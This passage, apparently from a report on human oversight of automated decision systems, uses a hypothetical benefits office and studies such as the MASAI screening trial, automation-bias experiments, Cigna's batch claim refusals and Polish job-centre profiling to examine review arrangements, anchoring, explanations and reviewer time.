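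If a person must approve every case, someone has at least opened each claimant's file, which may be what the law or the claimant wants. In the version that takes the least work, the reviewer sees the system's answer first and then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes this process in Catalonia, where prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Staff agree with the tool 96.8% of the time. They never have to record a judgment of their own, so the tool's assessment probably anchors theirs. The agreement rate alone doesn't prove this, since the tool may usually be right.

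Caseworkers can instead review only the uncertain cases, while the system decides the claims for which its confidence is high. Suppose that the 2,000 least certain claims contain 300 of the 500 errors. The same 20 caseworkers could spend 90 minutes on each of these claims, instead of 18 minutes on each of 10,000. If the extra time raises the detection rate to 60% and the false override rate stays at 3%, they catch 180 of the 300 errors but wrongly override 51 of the 1,700 correct recommendations. The final decisions then contain 371 errors: the 120 that caseworkers miss, the 51 they introduce, and the 200 among the 8,000 claims that nobody reviews.

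Most of the gain comes from choosing which claims the caseworkers review. In the uncertain group, 15% of the recommendations are wrong, so the caseworkers could wrongly change more than 10% of the correct ones before review made things worse. In the other 8,000 claims, only 2.5% are wrong. If the rushed caseworkers reviewed those as well, they would correct 80 errors and add 234. Even with missed errors counted three times, this would reduce harm by only 6 units and require opening 8,000 more files.

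How well this works depends on whether the system gives low confidence scores to the claims it is likely to get wrong. If the scores were worthless, the 2,000 claims would contain about 100 errors, like any other 2,000, and the office would end up with 497. Accuracy figures don't show how useful the scores are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. In the benefits office, that difference would mean reviewing 960 more claims a month.

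Article 22 of the GDPR is a further obstacle, because the system alone decides the 8,000 claims that nobody opens. Unless a law authorises automated refusals, the office would probably also have to send every recommended refusal to a caseworker, and would lose some of the time it had saved.

An office can also choose cases by a separate estimate of risk. Staff in some US states recheck applications for food benefits before payment (preauthorisation review). One state projected that three simple rules for selecting cases would reduce its payment error rate by about 25% (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). Its experienced caseworkers needed less than 5 minutes per case when they checked only income.

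Chohlas-Wood then simulated two aids for such reviewers. A statistical model ranks cases by their risk of containing an error, and a language model reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In this design, a caseworker makes the first decision and the AI helps a colleague check it. Under the main assumptions, review with the risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as review with both aids.

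That ratio reflects the simulation's assumptions more than the work of any real office. The simulation assumes that a reviewer takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of success for each part of a file she has to search, but takes 5 minutes and has an 80% chance for each real error that the AI flags. The advantage persisted across a wide range of other values, but Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that generative AI's ability to find these errors is largely unproven. The simulation also sets the false override rate at zero, because a check either corrects an error or leaves it. Neither a person nor an AI reading the file can flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

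*Independent second reading.* Many organisations require two people to approve an important step, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. The AI Act applies it to biometric matches, which two people must separately confirm. Whether the rule reduces errors depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two rushed caseworkers review each claim without seeing each other's answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can override the system, together they catch 64% of its errors but wrongly change 5.9% of its correct recommendations, and the total number of wrong decisions rises to 741. If both must agree to override, they wrongly change almost no correct recommendations but catch only 16% of the errors, which leaves 429 wrong decisions. If missed errors are counted three times, however, it is better to let either caseworker override.

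In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow to resolve disagreement (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The aim is to keep the extra detections from a second reading while avoiding some of the extra false alarms. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people screened, a modest gain for twice the reading.

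The arithmetic above also overestimates the benefit of a second reader, because two people who see the same file and the same recommendation will often miss the same errors. To keep the readings independent, the office would have to hide the first reader's answer from the second, and preferably the system's answer as well. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI served as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set risk score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them, so the AI could add suspicious cases but could not remove any that a radiologist had flagged.

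*Sampling after the fact.* An office can let decisions take effect and check a random sample later. If auditors examine 400 of the 10,000 claims and make no mistakes, they will find about 20 errors, and correcting these leaves 480. Sampling corrects few errors, but it gives the office an estimate of its error rate to within about two percentage points, which none of the other arrangements provides by itself.

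Such an estimate will affect how much American states pay for food benefits. State auditors take a random sample of households each month, re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits. But the sample covers only households that receive benefits, so it misses people whom a state wrongly turned away. The invented office would need to sample its refusals too. It should also avoid relying on sampling where the harm is hard to undo, since a correction six weeks later doesn't help someone who has already lost her home.

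*Leaving the decision to people.* Without the system, the caseworkers would make fewer errors than every other arrangement in the table if they made 250 a month, and more than every other arrangement if they made 800. The office should therefore measure their unaided error rate before it introduces the system, while they are still in practice. An office may also have reasons other than accuracy to keep a decision with people. The director who kept disability claims out of the system may have thought that they depend on facts that no form records, or that claimants should be able to explain themselves to the person who decides.

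An organization can use several arrangements at once. In the benefits office, people could decide disability claims, review other claims that are uncertain or refused, and audit a sample of all claims.

### MASAI: a trial of divided work

The leading test of dividing work between AI and people comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Most women screened don't have cancer, so most second readings find no cancer. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

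The trial took place at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's images were taken, software randomly assigned her examination to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. It assigned 105,934 women, and the researchers excluded 19 from the analysis. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group each woman was in, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The 16 radiologists did know, but they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

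In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is standard in the region, so the readings were not independent. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images. They were also told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

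| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. An earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, by Lång and colleagues, found an increase of about 20%, just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the system over time.

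The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that found nothing and the next scheduled one. These include cancers that the radiologists missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, only just meets that condition.

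The trial of AI-supported mammography screening does not establish a reduction in interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, but the confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* runs from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, and a radiologist quoted there calls the improvement clinically relevant.

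The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists may have found many of the others a screening round earlier than they otherwise would have, which could be a real benefit, but some might never have caused harm. The researchers found no increase in the low-grade tumours that most often lead to unnecessary treatment, which is reassuring, but Sánchez points out that the trial's endpoints included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

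MASAI is still the strongest evidence available for an organisation that wants to divide work between people and AI, because it was large, randomised and part of ordinary screening. Non-randomised studies also found gains, including two listed in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that detected 17% and 18% more cancers. MASAI covered one region, one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, which limits how far its results apply elsewhere.

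The trial compares two whole ways of working. Unlike the control group, the AI group had visible risk scores, marks on the images, an instruction to call back the women at highest risk, and fewer second readings. Any of these could have produced the additional detections, and the trial can't show which. In two earlier studies that added AI to a single reader in other ways, detection rose by only 4% to 5%. Hernström and colleagues think the way the radiologists used the AI may explain the difference, though the software may also explain it.

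It is even harder to tell from MASAI what human oversight contributed, because radiologists made the final decision in both groups and no group was screened by the AI alone. The system's own error rate is therefore unknown, as are the share of its errors that radiologists caught and the share of its correct results that they overrode. The trial's figures could have come from either good radiologists correcting a mediocre system or an excellent system whose advice radiologists sometimes wrongly rejected.

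Hernström and colleagues argue that it is important for radiologists to decide, because they called women back after only 38.9% of the examinations that the AI placed in the extra-high-risk group. The radiologists certainly prevented many false alarms that would have followed from calling back everyone in that group. But nobody would let the AI decide alone by that rule without first checking how many healthy women it would call back. The fair comparison is with the AI at its best threshold. Researchers could apply such a threshold to the stored scores, but women whom nobody called back had no biopsy, so some of the cancers would come to light only later or not at all.

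The benefits office could copy the design by having one caseworker read each claim and a second read the riskiest tenth. That would take 11,000 readings a month. It would save work only if two caseworkers currently read every claim, as two radiologists did in Sweden. If only one does, it would add 1,000 readings a month. The office would also find it harder to learn whether the change had worked, because a claimant it wrongly refuses may never come back, whereas a missed cancer is usually discovered in time.

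## Designing what the reviewer sees and does

Someone has to decide what caseworkers at the benefits office see when they open a claim. The obvious design puts the system's recommendation at the top, the claimant's documents below it and a confirm button at the bottom. A caseworker who sees "Refuse" first does a different job from one who reads the documents first, even if both have the same time and the same power to override the system.

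### What a recommendation does to judgment

People anchor on a recommendation, starting from it and adjusting too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measured this effect by comparing each participant's estimates without and with AI. The score is the size of the change in her estimate divided by the sum of that change and the remaining gap to the AI's figure. Suppose a caseworker estimates a claimant's monthly income at €1,000, sees the system's estimate of €1,500, and settles on €1,300. She has moved €300 and remains €200 away, so her score is 0.6. If the true figure is €1,500, the recommendation made her estimate more accurate.

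People also search for less information when a system advises them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. A caseworker makes a commission error if she follows the system's advice to refuse a claim even though the payslip shows that the claimant qualifies. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a housing supplement because the system never mentioned it.

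A third effect is that reviewers who feel the system is responsible for the result have less reason to check it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested for this effect with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher read a pupil's exercise that already carried a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, a checklist showed that four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The "fairness gap" is the distance between that mark and the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

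| Version | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, based on the adjusted difference; the plain averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, though the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too general.

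The teachers had the right answers but still left a gap of nearly 1.4 when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark. Seeing any mark may have mattered more than its source, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because no group marked the work without seeing an earlier mark.

After marking, the teachers rated the source's ability, responsibility and three other qualities. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted statistically for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. They fit the idea that people hand responsibility to a machine they consider competent, but Goulas and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's on average in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. An AI label does not always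 change how much people rely on advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much.

A harsh mark resembles a wrongful refusal, the error the benefits office most wants its caseworkers to catch. If caseworkers behave like the teachers, they will be slower to correct a wrongful refusal when it comes from the system.

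### When experts get wrong advice

The teachers had an easy task, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists on a hard one. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. It was right on all of the first 10 and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

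The last column of the table shows the result of applying the error formula from the previous section to those 40 mammograms. Accepting every suggestion would have produced an error rate of 30%.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied errors over 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
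| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Even the very experienced radiologists barely improved on suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time. Sánchez points out, though, that the study used no real AI and that the first 10 suggestions served to build trust. That order matters because people rely on a system more when they see its strengths before its weaknesses, according to research cited in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). The drop in accuracy also overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions, which presumably helped, rather than with unaided reading. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included unaided decisions, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

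People do not always rely too much on AI. In the 2025 *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work. People can also rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A strongly worded warning, or a screen that only makes caseworkers suspicious of the AI, could therefore add more errors than it removes.

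### Recording a judgment first

One remedy for anchoring is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways to discourage quick agreement. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

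| Share who picked the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | Over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation after an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles recovered a little under half of the loss in performance caused by wrong advice. Over all questions they made no significant difference, which implies that participants who faced them benefited slightly less from the AI's correct suggestions. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making participants answer first over making them wait.

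*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern among experts doing their usual work. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task, although extra time is the usual objection to adding a second step. But they rarely changed their first answer, and they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on this task, so those who saw its output from the start gained slightly from following it.

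First answers seem to stick partly because people feel sure of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident the participant was, the lower the odds of switching to the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58), even after allowing for who was right. This finding is only suggestive, because the study had just 27 participants and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better than with conventional resources whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own, so the order may matter less than its advocates hope.

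If people rarely revise their judgments, an office can use a procedure that does not depend on them doing so. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines one in which a person and an AI system judge independently and a person who has not seen the AI's advice makes the final decision. In a comparison of more than 50,000 human choices, the procedure did better than showing people AI advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

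The benefits office could accept any decision on which the caseworker and the system agree, and send the rest to a second caseworker who sees neither answer. Suppose that caseworkers working alone get 8% of claims wrong and the system gets 5% wrong, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be wrong on 40 of the 10,000 claims, and they will disagree on 1,220. If the second caseworker also gets 8% of the disputed claims wrong, that adds 98 errors, for a total of 138. That total is too low, because disputed claims will be harder than average. Still, even if the second caseworker got just over a third of them wrong, the office would make fewer than the 500 errors the system makes alone.

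This procedure would take more time, because caseworkers would have to decide every claim properly themselves, which the office presumably bought the system to avoid. It makes more sense for claims already picked out for review.

### Showing the system's confidence

The EDPS wants decision-support systems to give confidence scores, so that operators can judge how far to trust an output. *First Impressions* (2026) cites some support for this, an experiment on housing estimates in which a confidence score brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability. In the meal experiment, however, some participants saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the system was unsure, and they showed no statistically significant improvement over those who saw only the explanation.

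Showing scores also carries a risk, because a caseworker who reads "97% confident" has less reason to look for errors. In the earlier example, 200 of the system's 500 errors were among the claims with high scores. Showing a warning only on doubtful claims doesn't avoid this risk, because caseworkers will soon learn that no warning means a high score.

Reviewers also need to know what the number means. Fogliato and colleagues had to explain to their radiologists that the AI's confidence might not match how often it was right. The office can instead show a frequency from its own audits, such as "In claims like this one, the system was wrong 15 times in 100." A caseworker can act on that without knowing how the software computes its score. But the office has to keep the figure up to date, because one from last year's version of the system could mislead her more than having no figure at all.

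### When explanations help

An explanation should let the reviewer see when the recommendation is wrong, but often it doesn't. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, had 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, choose antidepressants for fictional patients. A choice scored 1 if it was the drug experts thought best and 0 if it was a poor one. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.262 with a wrong recommendation and a short list of the patient's features behind it. They felt just as confident with the wrong recommendation as without one.

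Clinicians given wrong recommendations did badly with or without an explanation. They averaged 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with an empty one containing only the fact that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes, and 0.327 with relevant prescribing rules. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so it is safer to conclude that a simple explanation gave no protection than that it caused the poor results. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from another experiment, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm that biased advice did to clinicians' accuracy.

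Clinicians with no knowledge of machine learning followed the recommendations more often than those who knew it very well (34% against 5%). Among the Greek teachers, by contrast, the label's effect was clearest in those most confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. An office therefore shouldn't assume that its most technically confident caseworkers will be either its best or its worst reviewers.

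*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. Online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, named an exit, and for half the participants it also highlighted the path. The highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer in small and medium mazes, but people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50.

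Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by effort. Tracing a line through a large maze is much less work than solving it, while in a small maze the line saves little. In their other experiments, explanations helped more when they were easier to read, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more. On this account, people over-rely on AI when they decide that checking its answer isn't worth the effort, so a designer can reduce over-reliance by making checking easier.

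The maze explanation also exposed the AI's errors to anyone who traced the path, because the path ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The clinicians' list named facts that were true of the patient whether or not the drug suited her, so checking them could not reveal a bad recommendation. However, the researchers designed the maze paths to expose errors, and a real system may well give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

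In the benefits office, an explanation like those the clinicians saw would be "Main factors: income, household size, work history." One closer to those in the maze task would be "Income of €1,480 is above the limit of €1,400; see payslip, page 3." If page 3 shows €1,180, the caseworker finds the error in seconds. She will still miss errors about facts that aren't in the documents, such as a partner who moved out last month.

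### Fluent text

Language models can write explanations for anything, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that their fluency makes advice seem more credible. The effort account also suggests caution, because a fluent paragraph about a claimant's circumstances takes longer to check against the file than a figure with a page number, and it gives the reader no obvious place to start.

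Wrong advice from language models misleads people. The review of AI in psychology describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects named in its title. Neither result shows that fluency is the cause, because a suggested category alone misled the radiologists in the mammography experiment. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice in polished and in bare form. Sánchez, reviewing work on clinical reasoning up to 2026, found no study that had tested this directly.

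Adding a chat window will not necessarily help reviewers judge an AI's recommendations. According to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, being able to question an AI can help people rely on it more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but it can also lead them to accept wrong answers. A caseworker who asks the system why it recommended refusing a claim will probably get a better-written argument for refusal. A list of the passages in the file that count against the recommendation would be more useful to her, though this idea is also untested.

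### Written reasons and delays

Offices often require a written reason when a caseworker overrides the system but not when she agrees with it, so agreeing takes less effort. If people weigh effort as the maze experiments suggest, the rule will reduce overrides of both wrong and right recommendations. A fairer rule would require a written reason in either case.

The evidence that written reasons help is thin. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) states that asking people to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice has reduced over-reliance. But it relies on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who made people answer first, wait or click, and did not ask them to write anything. A study of diabetes prediction cited in *First Impressions* provides somewhat closer evidence, finding that explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance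 and improved accuracy.

Writing reasons also takes time. At two minutes each, reasons for all 10,000 claims would take 333 hours a month, or 11% of the 20 caseworkers' 3,000 hours. Under pressure, people will paste in the system's own explanation. Naming the document that settles a claim takes less time than writing a paragraph, and a colleague can check the answer.

A compulsory delay is easier to build but harder to justify. Thirty seconds on every claim would take 83 hours a month. In the meal experiment, the delay helped when the AI was wrong, but it came before the suggestion appeared, when participants could still form their own view. A delay after the recommendation appears doesn't give caseworkers that chance, so they only wait longer before agreeing with it.

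Participants in the meal experiment also tended to dislike the designs under which they caught more errors. An office that chooses a screen by staff satisfaction survey may pick the one with which reviewers catch the fewest errors. But it can't ignore their dislike, since unhappy reviewers find ways around a screen. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with experience of the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it frustrating and ineffective. They wanted to know their role and where the AI tended to fail, to contribute something meaningful, and to be able to consult others.

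No screen will make up for too little time, training or incentive to disagree.

### A review screen for the benefits office

The office sends its caseworkers the 2,000 least certain claims and all remaining claims that the system recommends refusing, say 1,600. The new screen shows them each claim in this order.

| Step | What appears | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claimant's documents and the rules for this benefit, with no recommendation, score or colour code | The caseworker has nothing to anchor on |
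| 2 | Blank fields for the facts that decide the claim, such as income and household size, then "pay", "refuse" or "need more information", with nothing selected in advance | She commits to a view, and the office has a record that she formed one |
| 3 | The system's recommendation, with its facts beside hers, the differences marked and a link from each fact to its source | She can check a disagreement about income without rereading the file |
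| 4 | How often the system was wrong on similar claims in recent audits | She learns how reliable it is after forming her own view |
| 5 | If she and the system agree, a question: which document settles this claim? | The effort is the same for paying and refusing |
| 6 | If they disagree, a button to contact the claimant and one to pass the claim to a colleague, who starts again at step 1 | People rarely revise a first answer, so a fresh reader decides |

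Step 2 takes the most time and contributes most to the review. Because the reviewer types in the facts as well as her verdict, the comparison in step 3 can expose a misread payslip even when she and the system reach the same answer. The record this step leaves is also useful evidence under the GDPR's test for automated decisions.

In the sixth step, a colleague decides the case when the caseworker disagrees, whereas most review screens let the caseworker decide on the spot. The caseworker may well be right, but she is the person least likely to notice if she isn't, and the colleague has no first answer to defend. If the colleague needs a fact that only the claimant knows, the colleague should ask for it before deciding.

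In this design, a caseworker can guess the system's recommendation just from seeing a claim in her queue, because every recommended refusal goes to a caseworker and most recommended payments don't. The office can make the guess less reliable by adding 400 randomly chosen claims that the system would pay with high confidence. These claims can also form part of the office's audit and hide the seeded errors it will need for testing.

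That makes 4,000 claims a month. If a fifth of them also go to a second caseworker, the office needs 4,800 readings. Its 3,000 hours allow about 37 minutes for each, compared with 18 when caseworkers opened every claim. If caseworkers find that typing in the facts takes most of the extra time, the office should drop fields that rarely decide a claim before it considers moving the recommendation back to the top.

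## Giving overseers time, skill and authority

Caseworkers can have 37 minutes per reading only if the benefits office keeps all 20 of them. The office probably bought the system to manage with fewer caseworkers, and the fewer it keeps, the less carefully they can check each claim.

### Minutes per claim

If each claim takes six minutes to check, checking all 10,000 takes 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time reviewers working 150 hours each. At one minute a claim, it takes 167 hours, slightly more than one reviewer works in a month. In practice, managers often start from the number of posts they can pay for. If the budget covers two reviewers, each claim gets 1.8 minutes, even if nobody has asked whether that is enough.

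A caseworker with six minutes per case can read a payslip and a tenancy agreement and compare them with the recommendation, but with one minute she can only read the recommendation and perhaps open one document. Suppose that reviewers who have one minute per case catch 5% of the system's errors and never change a correct recommendation. The office then ends the month with 475 errors instead of 500, all of them approved by a caseworker.

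Reviewing fewer claims gives overseers more time for each one. The review screen described earlier requires 4,800 readings a month, so seven reviewers could spend 13 minutes on each. A single reviewer would have less than two minutes, too little to type in the facts before seeing the recommendation. If a recession raised the number of readings by half, the seven reviewers would have about nine minutes for each. The office could set a minimum time per claim and let the queue grow until it can hire more reviewers, but claimants would wait longer for their money.

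Careful review can also use up the time that the system was meant to save. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) describes a trial in which British universities and colleges used AI to mark students' work under human oversight. The organisers worried that academics might glance at the work and the AI's feedback and click "next". They attributed this risk to the trial's aim of reducing workload, since there was little reason to use AI if academics had to put significant effort into checking. Tom Moule of Jisc, which supported the trial, suggested that the gain might be richer feedback for the same effort. An office that has already promised to cut its payroll can't choose better work over saved time.

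In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to the report, a program called PxDx flagged claims when the treatment didn't match Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and the doctors then refused the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. At 1.2 seconds each, one person could clear the benefits office's 10,000 claims in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

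Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It added that the check takes place after treatment and so denies nobody care. That may reduce the harm from a refusal, although the patient may still have to pay for the treatment. But 1.2 seconds is still too short to check a claim. The doctor's signature is useful only if it catches errors in the list of accepted treatments, and a doctor who never opens the file is unlikely to notice them.

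### Overrides in Polish job centres

Staff at Poland's job centres were formally allowed to override an automated system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they rarely did. The centres used the system from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the system scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The score put each person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. Profile III covered 33% of the unemployed, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The job centres had no support to offer most people in that profile.

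Counsellors could change the profile. About half of them (49.3%) did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. In the benefits office, the same rate would mean 58 overrides a month. Even if all of them were right, caseworkers would catch less than 12% of the system's 500 errors. A similar calculation isn't possible for Poland, because the figures don't include how often the profiles were wrong.

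Several things discouraged overrides. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept it. The screen also displayed a warning that the system recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. Interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. In that time a counsellor had to ask the questions, enter the answers and judge whether the result made sense.

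The EDPS adds that counsellors lacked clear guidance on when to override the system, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In its training material, the ministry did tell counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. That advice treats the override as protection against dishonest claimants and does not help counsellors recognise the system's mistakes.

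Staff could also influence the result less visibly, by choosing which answers to tick. The 22 answers to a question about what made it hard to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the lack of an address. Another tactic was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that even staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

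The 0.58% figure therefore understates how much counsellors shaped the outcomes. Their workarounds also left the ministry with no record of where the questionnaire failed, and so less reason to fix it. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four kinds of influence on oversight by frontline staff. A better screen would mainly have addressed technology.

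### Company interests and biased advice

Employers can influence overrides without forbidding them. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a European Commission experiment in which 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Hiring professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done more sums, and lending professionals earned more if they chose someone who had repaid more.

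One group decided without AI. A second got advice from a "generic" system that used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. This system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A third group got advice from a "fair" system that left out gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

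Participants were equally likely to follow either system, but followed neither very closely. Even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, in which people are too ready to reject a machine's advice. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with the fair system, and those using the generic system discriminated against women. Even weak influence was enough to reverse the result for women because the advice consistently pushed in the same direction. The fair system did not reduce bias over nationality.

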